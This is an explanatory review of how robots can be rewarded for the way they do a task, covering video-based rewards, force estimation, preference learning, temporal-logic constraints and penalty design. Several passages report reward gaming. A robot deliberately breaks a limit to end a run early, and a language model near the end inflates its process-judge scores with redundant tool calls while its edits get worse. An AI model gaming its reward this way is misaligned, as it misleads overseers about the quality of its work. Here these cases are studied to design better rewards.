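People carrying a full cup past someone in a chair usually walk around them without being told to. A recording shows this good conduct, while a photograph of the delivered cup does not. Video shows the order of steps, the path and the speed fairly well, but it shows force poorly and cost and feelings hardly at all. A reward based on the whole recording can use what is visible, but it may also reinforce habits that nobody cares about.

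### What the camera records

In their survey of first-person video, Wang and colleagues list the order of actions, changes in objects and task progress among what these recordings show. Video also shows the speed and path of the hands. A wall camera can show how far the cup stayed from a seated person, but a head camera points where its wearer looks and may leave the seated person out. Some care is visible too, such as a second hand under the cup or a slower approach to the table.

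Other parts of the process leave only hints:

- **Grip force.** Fingers look much the same round a cup whether they hold it lightly or tightly.
- **Effort.** A strong person may lift a heavy pan as smoothly as a light one.
- **Heat.** The video may show someone reaching for a cloth, but not how hot the handle is.
- **Money.** Cheap oil and expensive oil look alike in the pan.
- **Bystanders' feelings.** A seated person may smile at someone who has just annoyed them.

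Even the moment of contact can be hard to see. *TouchAnything* (2026) notes that the hand or the object often hides where they touch, and adds wrist cameras, which improved its estimates of touch. *OPENTOUCH* (2025), a collection of first-person videos with readings from touch-sensing gloves, includes moments when the hand is completely out of frame.

Dessalene, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *FEEL (Force-Enhanced Egocentric Learning)* that people can't reliably label force by watching, because objects often respond too subtly. They recorded about 27 hours of kitchen work using gloves with force sensors on the fingertips and palms. Three contact detectors trained on people's labels agreed with the gloves on 45–60% of test images, where guessing would be right about half the time. A detector trained on the glove data agreed on 96%. The comparison favours the glove-trained detector because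 it had already seen this kind of glove, but it also did better than the others on one of two datasets without gloves.

### Estimating force from video

Models can now estimate some of the missing force. *EgoPhys* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used head-camera videos of people moving things such as drawers and doors with a gripper that measures force. On 36 test clips, the model's estimates of peak force were off by 5.2 newtons on average, a relative error of about 30%. Its estimates of mechanical work, the energy the gripper transfers to the object, were off by an average of 0.89 joules, but the average relative error was 124%, so the model is a poor guide to effort. The researchers split 336 clips from 22 recordings at random, so the test probably included rooms and furniture that also appeared in training.

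*VidForce* (Mohiuddin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates force from video filmed from the side. On clips of a gripper, its average error in peak force was 4.8 newtons. The error averaged 4.2 newtons when the true peak was below 20 newtons and 7.3 when the peak was higher, and the model tended to underestimate force in the heaviest interactions.

The videos of bare hands had no measurement of the person's force, so Mohiuddin and colleagues paired each video with a recording of a gripper doing the same thing to the same object, and used the gripper's force as the target. The model's estimates differed from these targets by 10.6 newtons on average. This target is useful for a robot that has to open the same drawer, but it doesn't capture how the person did it. If one person eases a drawer shut and another shoves it, there is no reason to expect the paired gripper recordings to show different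 forces.

Force estimates can still improve how a robot works. Mohiuddin and colleagues simulated opening an empty drawer in two ways, with a force that varied as it did in a demonstration and with a constant pull at the same peak force. Both opened the drawer fully, but the constant pull slammed it into its stop with 1.14 joules of energy, while the varying force brought it to rest with almost none.

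Gloves with sensors can measure the force a person applies. *EgoTac* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to estimate this force from first-person videos of people wearing gloves with 264 force sensors. On new recordings with the same gloves, the average error was below 0.06 newtons at each point of contact. That average includes points where the force was only just above 0.05 newtons, so the error may not be small relative to the force. On data from a different glove, the researchers could test only whether the estimated force rose and fell at the right times, because they had no reliable way to convert that glove's readings to newtons.

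Force remains harder to estimate from video when the hands are bare. In *TouchSight*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 500 hours of glove recordings. Their estimates had a correlation over time of 0.57 with the measured force for videos of gloved hands. To test bare hands, they had a video generator replace the gloves with skin and kept the original force readings. The correlation fell to 0.27, even though the model had trained on other videos altered this way.

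Gloves with fingertip sensors can change how people handle things. *ForceBand* (2026) proposes a wristband that senses muscle activity instead.

Holding up a 300-gram cup of water takes an upward force of about 3 newtons, which is less than the average error of either model that estimates peak force. Such models may be able to tell a stiff oven door from a loose drawer, but they are unlikely to show whether somebody held a paper cup gently.

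### Following the demonstration instead of its last frame

A reward can use the visible part of the process by comparing the robot's whole video with the person's. The simplest method compares the first frame with the first, the second with the second, and so on. This penalizes a robot for working slower or faster than the person, even when the robot does everything correctly.

Optimal transport is more flexible. It treats the robot's video and the person's video as collections of frames and pairs the frames so that the total difference is as small as possible. If the videos are equally long, each robot frame pairs with one of the person's frames. The robot loses reward in proportion to the difference between the paired frames. But the pairing ignores when each frame occurs, so the robot's first frame can match the person's last.

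Suppose a spoon has touched raw chicken. In a four-frame demonstration, a person rinses the spoon, stirs the soup with it, puts it on the counter and leaves it there. One robot does the same but takes twice as long to rinse. Another stirs the soup first and rinses the spoon afterwards. Both leave a clean spoon on the counter, and the soup looks the same in both cases, but the second robot may have contaminated it.

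Each pair of frames that show different steps counts as one mismatch. Dynamic time warping, in the fourth column, keeps the steps in order but lets one frame match several.

| Robot's four frames | Frame by frame | Optimal transport | Dynamic time warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinse, stir, counter, counter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rinse, rinse, stir, counter | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Stir, rinse, counter, counter | 2 | 0 | 2 |

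Optimal transport gives the unhygienic run a perfect score because that run contains the same four pictures as the demonstration. It gives the run with the longer rinse a lower score. Frame-by-frame matching penalises the two runs equally. Only time warping penalises the swap without penalising the longer rinse.

Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, give a similar example in which a robot visits every place in reverse order and loses no reward under optimal transport. They also found that time warping lets a robot stay at an intermediate step for most of the run with little penalty, because many robot frames can match one frame of the demonstration. In the kitchen example, the robot could keep stirring, and only its last frame would have to match the spoon on the counter.

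*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024) restores some of the order by allowing matches only between frames at similar times. This assumes that the robot moves at about the person's speed. The width of the time window also matters, because a window of one frame either way would still let the spoon's two steps be matched in reverse order.

### Checking the steps in order

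Huey and colleagues propose a reward called ORCA, which measures how well the robot has covered the demonstration's frames in the right order. P(t, j) is close to 1 if the robot's frame t looks like frame j of the demonstration, and close to 0 if it doesn't. C(t, j) is the coverage of the first j frames by time t, with C(t, 0) = 1. It equals the larger of C(t − 1, j), which preserves the coverage already achieved, and C(t, j − 1) × P(t, j), which gives credit for frame j only in proportion to how well the robot has covered the frames before it. If the demonstration has n frames, the reward at time t is C(t, n − 1) × P(t, n), so the robot earns most by covering the earlier frames and then staying at the last one.

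A reward that reflects a preference about order has to keep track of earlier steps, and coverage does this. Suppose P is 1 for a match and 0.1 for a mismatch, and the demonstration is shortened to three frames: rinse, stir, counter. If the robot follows this order, the coverage of the first two frames reaches 1, and the reward when it puts down the spoon is 1. If it stirs first, it gets only 0.1 for stirring, because it hasn't rinsed yet. Rinsing later brings the coverage of the first frame to 1, but the robot doesn't stir again, so the coverage of the first two frames stays at 0.1, and so does the reward at the end.

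Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten simulated tasks with demonstrations that ran at normal speed for the first fifth and then five to ten times faster. Robots trained with ORCA earned 50% of the expert's return on average, compared with 11% for the time-limited version of optimal transport and 4% for the ordinary version. But the first half of ORCA's training used the time-limited reward, to give the robot a better starting point. This stage mattered most when the demonstrations kept their original speed. ORCA then averaged 57% with the stage and 33% without it. In one task, a robot that skipped this stage pushed a bottle directly instead of picking up a stick to push it with, and got partial credit for grasping the stick because it was close enough to it.

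### Copying what nobody cares about

A reward for matching every frame of a video cannot distinguish a hygienic step from a habit. Suppose the person scratches their nose between rinsing and stirring, and one frame of the video shows it. A robot that rinses, stirs and puts down the spoon never matches that frame, so its coverage there is at most 0.1. This factor carries over to every later frame, and the final reward is 0.1. Under ORCA, leaving out the scratch therefore lowers the reward as much as rinsing the spoon too late.

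More recordings would help, since few other people would scratch their nose at that moment. But the people recorded may share habits that don't matter, such as stirring clockwise. There may also be something that does matter but that none of them did because the situation never arose, such as waiting for a child to move away from the stove.

### Rewarding the way objects move

One way to avoid copying a person's mannerisms is to ignore the person and follow the objects. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, trained models on kitchen and household videos to predict how points on the relevant objects would move next. The robot then receives a reward at each step for moving the objects in the predicted direction:

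reward = sum over points of max(cos θ, 0)

where θ is the angle between a point's predicted and actual movement. A point that moves exactly as predicted contributes 1, one that is 60 degrees off contributes 0.5, and one that moves sideways or backwards contributes nothing.

They tested this on a real arm that had learned each task from ten demonstrations and then practised for 100 attempts, which took an hour or slightly more. They compared it with VIP, the reward based on distance to a goal image.

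| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP | After practice with predicted motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23% | 77% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 8% | 73% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 22% | 57% |

Each figure measured after practice is an average of three training runs, and the results varied a lot between runs. In one failed attempt, the robot missed the microwave's handle but pulled back anyway. VIP still gave it some reward for making the right movement, but the new method gave it none because the microwave hadn't moved.

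Verghese and Atkeson write that their reward encourages a robot to match the outcomes of people's actions instead of the actions themselves. The reward uses outcomes at every step, so it keeps some information about process and can reflect the order in which objects move and the direction of their path. Its terms also don't cancel over a run, unlike the changes in a progress score. If the model has learned that people carry cups around a seated person, run C loses reward as the cup crosses the person's face and doesn't regain it later.

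It is less certain that the model would learn this, because its training minimises squared error, which favours the average of what people do. If half of them go round a chair on the left and half on the right, the average direction leads straight at the chair. The researchers also tried a diffusion model, which can represent several possible movements. It predicted motion more accurately, but they didn't use it because it was much slower.

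The reward leaves out the movement of the hands, so it wouldn't reflect where the robot's elbow went. It also doesn't include force or the size of each movement, so a jerk and a gentle push in the same direction earn the same reward. A robot that follows the same path in twice as many steps collects about twice the reward before discounting.

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) predicts how an embedding of the camera picture should change during a successful run, and rewards the robot for matching both the direction and the size of that change. A full match earns 1, the opposite change earns −1, and no change earns about −0.3. A change in the right direction earns only 0.35 if it is twice or half the predicted size. This discourages a robot from rushing, but also from slowing down near a person if the demonstrators didn't.

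### How people decide whether the style matters

People face the same problem when they learn by watching, and experiments with infants suggest one way people might solve it. Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005), in *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, had an adult make a toy mouse hop across a mat with sound effects. When the mouse ended up in a toy house, the infants usually just put it in the house. When there was no house, they copied the hopping and the sounds. Carpenter and colleagues propose that infants treat the movement as the goal when they see no other goal.

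This rule would be a reasonable starting point for a robot, but it could lead to the wrong conclusion about the cup. A cup on a table is as obvious an end point as a mouse in a house, so a robot following it would ignore the detour round the seated person.

Another clue is whether the person had an easier option. *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006) describes a 2002 experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király in which 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, 69% of the infants used their own heads if the adult's hands had been free, compared with 21% if she had been holding a blanket around herself. On the usual interpretation, the infants reasoned that an adult with free hands must have had some reason to use her head, while one holding a blanket had no choice.

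Schwier and colleagues found a similar pattern in 12-month-olds. An adult made a toy dog jump into a house through the chimney, and 13 of 16 infants copied this when the door had been open, compared with 7 of 16 when it had been locked. But the difference came mainly from the infants' second attempt, and many also put the dog through the door.

Other researchers dispute that infants reason in this way. *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* replicated the original result, with 10 of 14 infants copying the adult whose hands were free and 4 of 14 copying the one whose hands were occupied. But when infants had first become familiar with the adult's occupied hands, 11 of 15 copied her. This suggests that, without that familiarity, the unusual sight of her hands distracted infants from what she did with her head. If they had been reasoning about her lack of choice, familiarity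 shouldn't have made them copy her more.

Paulus and colleagues proposed in 2011 that infants copy an action when the adult's posture is similar to their own and the action has a visible effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that the results behind this proposal have other explanations. A later experiment, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no significant difference between infants who watched an adult with covered hands and those who watched an adult with visible hands. Within the first 20 seconds, 10 of 20 infants in the covered-hands group copied the adult, as did 4 of 10 in the visible-hands group. With so few infants, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

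The reasoning may be useful for robots whether or not infants use it. If a box blocks the direct way to the table, a robot could learn little about courtesy from the person's detour. If the direct way is open and the person still goes round the chair, they probably had a reason. A robot would need to recognise the easier option to draw this conclusion, and it still couldn't be sure of the reason, since the person might be avoiding a wet patch on the floor.

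### Why a robot may need to do it differently

People also work in ways that suit their own bodies. Wang and colleagues point out that human hands and robot grippers differ in shape and how they can move. Someone may steady a full cup with five fingers and feel it begin to slip, while a robot with two fingers and no sense of touch may have to hold it lower down and move more slowly. Rewarding the robot for copying the person's grip could make it more likely to spill. Huey and colleagues acknowledge that ORCA fails if the demonstration contains a step the robot's body can't reach.

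Some human precautions are unnecessary for a robot. A person uses a cloth to pick up a hot pan, but a metal gripper may not need one. In other cases the robot needs more caution than the person. If a robot's moving arm weighs 20 kilograms and a person's weighs 4, the robot's arm has five times as much kinetic energy at the same speed, so the robot may be dangerous at a speed that is safe for a person.

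It therefore makes more sense for the robot to copy the effect the person's movements had on others, such as keeping the cup away from someone's face, than to copy the exact angle of the elbow. Even then, if the person passed half a metre from the chair, the robot may have to leave more room, because people often want more distance from a tall or fast robot.

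## How can process preferences be put into what a robot learns?

Copying a demonstration doesn't show a robot which parts of it matter, but people can convey this more directly by comparing runs, writing down requirements, sorting the training data by how each run went, or stating a preference along with the task. Researchers have tried all four methods, and each has changed how robots do a task, usually without making them succeed much less often. But someone has to name or measure the quality that matters first, and none of the main experiments asked bystanders what they thought of the robot's behaviour.

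### Comparing runs one quality at a time

Researchers usually show people two runs and ask which is better overall, but that question has no clear answer when one run is faster and the other gentler. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues instead ask about one quality at a time in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). A person watches two videos side by side and, for each quality, such as speed or hygiene, picks the better run or calls them equal. In some tasks, people also choose the qualities. When the task was to put toast on a plate, people compared 295 pairs of runs and used 41 different labels for the qualities.

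A reward model then learns to score a run τ on a quality l, written r(τ | l). Its training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(run 1 beats run 2 on l) = σ(r(τ₁ | l) − r(τ₂ | l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The loss for one comparison is −log of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose a person compares two runs on the quality "keeps away from people", and the model gives run A a score of 2 and run C, in which the cup crosses someone's face, a score of 0. The model then predicts an 88% chance that the person prefers run A. The loss is 0.13 if the person chooses run A and 2.13 if they choose run C. If the person judges the pair on five qualities, the five losses are added together.

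A run's score is the sum of the scores at sampled moments of the video, and each of these depends on everything up to that moment. If the robot gets a low score as the cup crosses someone's face, that score stays in the total, whereas a progress reward would cancel it.

Torne and colleagues add each run's score on each quality to the robot's instruction during training, instead of combining the qualities into one reward with a weight for each. For example, the instruction for one toast run includes a speed score of 0.5 and a hygiene score of −2.1, measured in standard deviations from the average. The robot trains on both good and bad runs, and learns to reproduce the actions that went with each set of scores. After training, a user can ask for high scores on every quality.

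In four tasks on a real arm, robots trained this way succeeded 75% of the time on average. The best alternative, imitating demonstrations and successful runs, averaged 37%, and training on overall preferences averaged 33–34%. More labels don't explain the gap, because one group of robots trained on overall preferences had about as many labels in most tasks.

The 38 points don't measure how much more considerate the robots became, because Torne and colleagues report only a single success rate for each task. One of the four tasks, putting a cube in a particular bowl, also involved an outcome preference. They did observe that robots trained only on success put plates in the right places but often dropped them.

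In a simulated task that isolates process better, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the only fast demonstrations used the left-hand peg. When trained on separate preferences for speed and peg, the robot always succeeded and took 253 steps on average, compared with more than 390 for robots trained on overall preferences.

The method's main drawback is that people have to compare new runs in each round of training. Naming several qualities for each pair made labeling about 1.85 times faster per label, since one viewing produced several labels. The user must also choose target scores that the robot can achieve at the same time. The reward model receives only one frame in every 10 to 60, depending on the task, so it could miss a brief knock even if somebody had named "damage" as a quality.

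### Writing the requirement down

An owner who already knows that contact force must stay below 200 newtons can write that requirement in signal temporal logic (STL) instead of comparing videos. STL also gives each run a margin showing how far the run was from breaking the requirement. In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model to take an STL formula as input, along with the camera images and the instruction.

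Their robot is a simulated drone that visits places in a warehouse in a set order. A formula might require the drone to stay below a certain height for the first ten seconds. The researchers recorded 3,000 flights and generated formulas at random. A program then checked which flights met which formulas, so nobody had to label the flights by hand. The same flight could meet one formula and break another.

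The model first learned to imitate flights that met the given formula. It then learned from pairs of flights with the same task and formula, where one flight met the formula and the other broke it. This second stage increased the model's preference for the flight that met the formula relative to the one that broke it. An extra training term discouraged the model from widening this gap by getting worse at reproducing both flights.

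The table shows the results for formulas that appeared in training. The last two rows show an alternative in which training directly increases the margin.

| Training | Requirement met | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the formula | 41.3% | 90.5% |
| First stage only | 61.7% | 87.2% |
| Both stages | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| Imitation plus a reward for the margin | 76.2% | 68.5% |
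| The same, with twice the weight on the margin | 78.8% | 45.0% |

The full method raised satisfaction from 50.0% to 74.8% for formulas with familiar structures but new numbers, and from 56.8% to 82.0% for formulas with new structures. Task success never fell by more than 1.8 points.

Rewarding the margin did much more harm because the reward keeps growing after the drone has met the requirement. With the doubled weight, the average margin was nearly three times that of the full method, but the worst violation was also more than three times as large. The drone met many requirements with more margin than necessary while still violating others badly.

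The original model met 41–57% of the formulas without receiving them, so many of them must have been easy to meet. Wang and colleagues assume that the requirements in the formulas never conflict with the task. The formulas cover only the drone's position over time, so they could keep it away from a fixed place but not from a moving person.

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses signal temporal logic (STL) for planning, so the robot doesn't need retraining for a new requirement. A vision-language model (VLM) translates the instruction into an STL formula, which the system divides into subtasks. Any requirement that must always hold, such as avoiding an obstacle, applies to every subtask. A controller then plans the movement, and a monitor checks how close the robot is to breaking each requirement. If the robot breaks one, the VLM receives the requirement, the time and the margin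 of the violation, and makes a new plan.

In 49 simulated tasks with extra requirements about position, order or timing, the robot using STeP completed 88% and broke a requirement in 20%. It completed 80% without breaking any, so about 9% of its successes involved a violation. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, completed only 35% of the tasks, and 60% of its successes involved a violation. STeP had an advantage in this comparison because it read the objects' exact positions from the simulator. On tasks without extra requirements, STeP succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 97% for π0.5.

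STeP can use only conditions from a fixed list, such as whether the robot has grasped an object. Someone would have to add a measure of distance from a person's face before the VLM could use it. The controller also looks only 1.6 seconds ahead. Torshizi and colleagues note that it can wait if it is early for a deadline but is less able to catch up if it is late.

### A penalty or a limit?

A formula can state a requirement without specifying how strictly the robot must follow it. STeP's controller minimises a total that includes departures from the planned path, effort and the weighted margin, so it can choose a movement that violates the requirement if that movement reduces the first two terms enough. The requirement is therefore a penalty rather than a limit, which would rule out the movement regardless of those reductions. The monitor may still trigger a new plan after a violation.

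The difference matters for runs A and B with the cup. Suppose success pays 1 point, each step costs 0.005, and force above 200 newtons costs λ for every 100 newtons. The careful run A takes 100 steps, and the rough run B takes 60 steps and presses the cabinet with 300 newtons. Their scores are

- run A: 1 − 100 × 0.005 = 0.5
- run B: 1 − 60 × 0.005 − λ = 0.7 − λ

Run B ranks above run A whenever λ is below 0.2. A hard limit of 200 newtons rules out run B, so run A ranks first.

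The break-even value depends on the other terms. If an impatient user doubles the penalty for each step to 0.01, run A scores 0 and run B scores 0.4 − λ, so λ must now exceed 0.4 to protect the cabinet. This makes the robot rougher even though the penalty for force hasn't changed. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) recommends choosing a penalty's weight by the scale of both the reward and the cost. In its experiments, when the cost for unsafe behaviour was lower, the penalty needed a larger weight to get similar results.

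The shape of the penalty matters too. *CSPO* (2026) explains that a smooth penalty, such as one on the square of the excess, typically enforces a limit exactly only as its weight approaches infinity. Suppose each extra 100 newtons saves time worth 0.2 points, and exceeding the limit by x hundred newtons is penalized by μx². The robot gains 0.2x − μx², which is highest at x = 0.1/μ, so it exceeds the limit by 10 newtons if μ is 1 and by 1 newton if μ is 10. A penalty proportional to the excess avoids this if its weight λ is above 0.2, because every newton over the limit then lowers the robot's score. But large weights can make training erratic and the robot too cautious.

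A limit on average cost can still allow run B. *RBGA* (2026), a method for robot hands, uses the standard definition of a constrained task, in which the robot maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost within a limit. Suppose the cost is the amount by which peak force exceeds 200 newtons, and the limit is 10 newtons. A robot that does run B one time in ten and run A otherwise has an average excess of exactly 10 newtons, so it meets the limit. Without a force penalty, its average score is 0.52, compared with 0.5 if it always did run A.

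A limit on average wear may be reasonable for a hinge, but few people would accept a robot that endangers them in one run out of ten. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) contrasts limits on an average, taken over all outcomes or only the worst ones, with methods that allow no violations.

### When hard limits fail

A strict limit is useless if the robot has to break it to do the task. In the audit by Fan and colleagues, there was one drawer task that no model completed without breaking a clause, so a designer who rejected every unsafe run would leave the robot no successes to learn from. Switching the clause off for such a task avoids this, but somebody has to foresee the conflict.

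Hard limits also give small differences too much importance. With a limit of 200 newtons, a run that peaks at 201 counts as unacceptable, and one that peaks at 199 counts as perfect. Errors in the force sensor could easily be larger than that difference.

Another problem is that enforcing a limit by ending the run weakens every other penalty, as *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) shows. If a violation ends the run with probability δ, a penalty for wasting energy at that moment is multiplied by 1 − δ. A penalty of 0.1 becomes 0.01 when δ is 0.9. When δ is 1, the penalty disappears, so a robot that is already pressing too hard has no reason to save energy.

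The robot may even break the limit on purpose. Suppose it can't find a way to the table and will lose 1 point in total by the time the run ends at 200 steps. If it rams the cabinet at step 10, the run ends and it loses only 0.05 points. The lunar paper addresses this by making every reward zero or positive, so the robot earns a little for saving energy instead of losing points for wasting it. Ending the run early then always means giving up possible rewards.

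A designer can combine a penalty for each newton of force above 200 with an absolute limit of, say, 400. The penalty gives the robot a reason to be gentle well before it reaches the limit, and the limit rules out a really violent push no matter how much time it would save.

### Choosing which runs to learn from

Many robots learn by imitation and have no reward to which a designer could add a penalty, but the designer can still choose what they imitate. Navasardyan and colleagues tested this with their 0-to-5 score for execution quality. They collected 1,926 simulated runs of a robot putting an object in a basket, disturbing the robot with pushes or by releasing its gripper early. They then trained new robots on equal amounts of video, selected in three ways. The table shows how often the new robots caused harm, such as a collision or a dropped object, in 200 test scenes.

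| Training frames | Random runs | Successful runs | Highest-scoring runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 47.2% | 40.1% | 31.9% |
| 24,000 | 39.8% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| 47,000 | 30.7% | 32.5% | 30.4% |

With the least data, selecting by quality also led to higher task success than selecting by success (95.9% versus 91.4%). The benefit nearly disappeared with the most data, when random selection did about as well. Even the best-trained robots caused harm in about 30% of runs, probably because a robot that imitates a clean run imperfectly can still bump into things. The scores came from the simulator's records. Selection from real videos would depend on judges that often misclassified severe harm in earlier tests.

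A robot can learn from pairs of runs what to avoid as well as what to copy. Fan and colleagues took 1,600 runs by π0.5 on one set of tabletop tasks and formed 607 pairs in which both runs started from the same position and succeeded, but only one met all the safety clauses. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred run more likely and the other less likely, relative to the original model.

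The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, and task success fell only from 99.5% to 98.7%. The best of the three reached 94.5%, so the other two averaged about 89%. Success labels could not have produced this improvement, because both runs in every pair would have had the same label. But the method needs some safe successes, so it couldn't form any pairs for the drawer task that no robot completed safely. It also covers only the eight kinds of clause in the audit, none of which concerns people.

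Both methods depend on good runs that already exist. Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, describe a way to go beyond them:

1. A formula scores every successful run on a quality, such as speed or how level a tray stayed.
2. The runs are divided into four equal groups, labelled 0 to 3 from worst to best.
3. The robot learns to imitate all of them, with the label as part of its input.
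4. The researchers ask it for label 3, collect new runs and keep the successes.
5. They label each new run by the quality it actually achieved, recalculate the four groups and train again.

The relabelling in the last step is called "hindsight" because it doesn't depend on what the researchers had asked for. As better runs accumulate, the standard for label 3 rises.

One test of this approach used a real robot arm carrying a tray of wine glasses, a task so hard that human operators succeeded in only 50 of 382 attempts. The average tilt was about 2.8 degrees, 27% less than with ordinary imitation, and the success rate rose from 30.7% to 42.0% over the rounds. In another task, the arm's rate of picking up cans from a conveyor belt rose from 8.2 to 13.0 a minute.

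Keeping the worse runs was important. When Kang and colleagues trained the conveyor robot on only the best 20% of runs, its rate fell from 8.3 to 6.3 cans a minute over the rounds. This seems to conflict with Navasardyan and colleagues' finding that robots trained on the best runs did better, but the experiments differed in their tasks and in how much variety remained after selection. Kang and colleagues suggest that slow or clumsy successes teach a robot how to complete the task in situations that the best runs don't cover.

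This approach is limited because it needs a formula for each quality, which is easy for speed or tilt, possible for distance from a face if the robot can locate it, and very hard for rudeness. The labels are also relative, so the best quarter of a rough collection may still be rough. Asking for label 3 in every round pushes the robot towards more of a quality, such as distance, but people dislike very wide detours as well as close passes.

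### Telling the robot along with the task

The simplest way for a user to express a preference is to say it. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots follow such statements. Each simulated task comes with a preference expressed in words about the movement (stay away from part of the table), the skill (turn the mug's handle outwards) or the user's habits (someone who likes to protect table surfaces would want a coaster).

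Without special training, π0.5 completed 97.5% of the tasks that came with a preference about movement, but it scored only 24.4% for satisfying the preference. Each completed run received a grade of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for satisfaction, and each failure received 0, so the robot averaged a quarter of a point per completed run. It might have followed the preference fully in a quarter of those runs, or only slightly in all of them. The task success rate gave almost no indication of how poorly the robot satisfied the preferences.

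After training on demonstrations that followed the preferences, the robot averaged 82.5% satisfaction across all three kinds of preference. But when the rooms were arranged differently, with the same tasks and preferences, satisfaction fell to 28.4% and task success fell to 37.5%. Much of the behaviour the robot had learned apparently depended on the particular scene.

People often leave a preference implicit. They may say that a mug has just come out of the microwave and expect the robot to use the handle. The specially trained robot scored 42.6% for preference satisfaction on instructions like this. When Li and colleagues mixed ordinary tasks into its training, that score rose to 70.1%, but its score on preferences about movement fell from 85.4% to 66.1%.

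### Whose preference should count?

With all of these methods, someone still has to decide what the robot should aim for. A user in a hurry might deduct only 0.1 points for every 100 newtons above the limit, while the owner, who pays for repairs, might deduct 0.5. With the original penalty per step, the user prefers run B, at 0.6 to 0.5, and the owner prefers run A, at 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging their deductions gives 0.3, which favors run A, so the robot is careful. But if a designer consults four such users for every owner, the average is 0.18, which favors run B, so the robot strains the cabinet.

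Pooling overall comparisons has a similar problem. If 60% of people prefer run B to run A, the Bradley–Terry model scores B about 0.41 higher. A robot trained to maximise that score would choose B every time, however strongly the other 40% objected.

Comparing one quality at a time makes the disagreement easier to see. The user and the owner can agree that run B was faster and run A gentler, and disagree only about whether speed or gentleness matters more. With the method of Torne and colleagues, the user's and owner's labels would be consistent, and the conflict would arise only when someone chose the target scores. This helps less when people disagree about the quality itself, for example about which side it is polite to pass on.

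The person in the chair has the weakest position, because the robot takes its instructions from the user. The person in the chair also gains nothing from a faster delivery and may not be able to avoid the robot. This is a good reason to protect bystanders with limits the user can't trade away, let the owner set limits on damage, and let the user choose among the remaining runs.

The main objection is that this gives every bystander a veto. If everyone in a narrow kitchen wants a metre of clearance, the robot may be unable to deliver anything. Some bystanders would also let it pass closer if that got it out of the way. A modest default distance that each person can change for themselves would avoid some of these conflicts. When no run satisfies everyone, the robot could ask before it moves.

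Giving a robot two conflicting instructions doesn't work well yet. When Li and colleagues gave a robot two conflicting preferences, its satisfaction score fell from 63.4% to 47.8%, even though it needed to satisfy only one of them. When a preference conflicted with the task, the robot followed the task in 33.3% of trials, the preference in 29.2%, and neither in 37.5%. Their benchmark doesn't test whether a robot can recognise a conflict, weigh the two sides or know when to ask.

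## When is it enough to reward the result?

Rewarding only the result is enough for some tasks, mainly when bad conduct would spoil the result or when the robot has no way to behave badly. Adding a process preference to the reward means somebody has to name the quality, measure it and decide whose wishes count. Most research on this question concerns language models that solve problems in writing. Its findings apply only partly to robots, because people can discard a bad derivation but can't undo a collision.

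### The case for outcome-only rewards

It is usually easier to check a result than to check how the task was done. A program can compare the answer to a sum with the correct one, and AI judges that watch robot videos are much better at telling whether a robot finished than how much harm it did. Checking results can also take less expertise. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of computer chips, where engineers can score a layout by its area and power consumption, but scoring each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. Sometimes people also don't mind how a robot succeeded, since evaluators often rate two successful runs as equal even when one included a bump or a second attempt.

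Rewarding a particular method can also prevent a machine from finding a better one, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and the required layout. The company skipped the usual first stage, in which a model imitates human-written solutions, because these often leave out checking and second thoughts. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning, although nobody had rewarded them.

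This is a good argument against making a robot copy a person's every movement, but a weaker one against setting limits on how it moves. A rule that the cup must stay 30 centimetres from people's faces still lets the robot find a path nobody has demonstrated.

Labelling each step also takes a lot of work. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected more than a million step labels to train a model to judge mathematical reasoning, and kept about 800,000. For most of the project, they accepted only labellers who had agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Providing final answers takes much less work. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, a final answer had one to four tokens (words or parts of words), while a full solution had hundreds.

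### Gaming the judge

A model scored on its process may also learn to raise that score without working well. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a language model to edit film trailers with software tools. One version received a reward only for the finished edit. In another, a second AI model also scored each turn. At first, these scores improved the model's use of tools and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later, it reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. Its process scores kept rising while it completed fewer tasks and its edits got worse.

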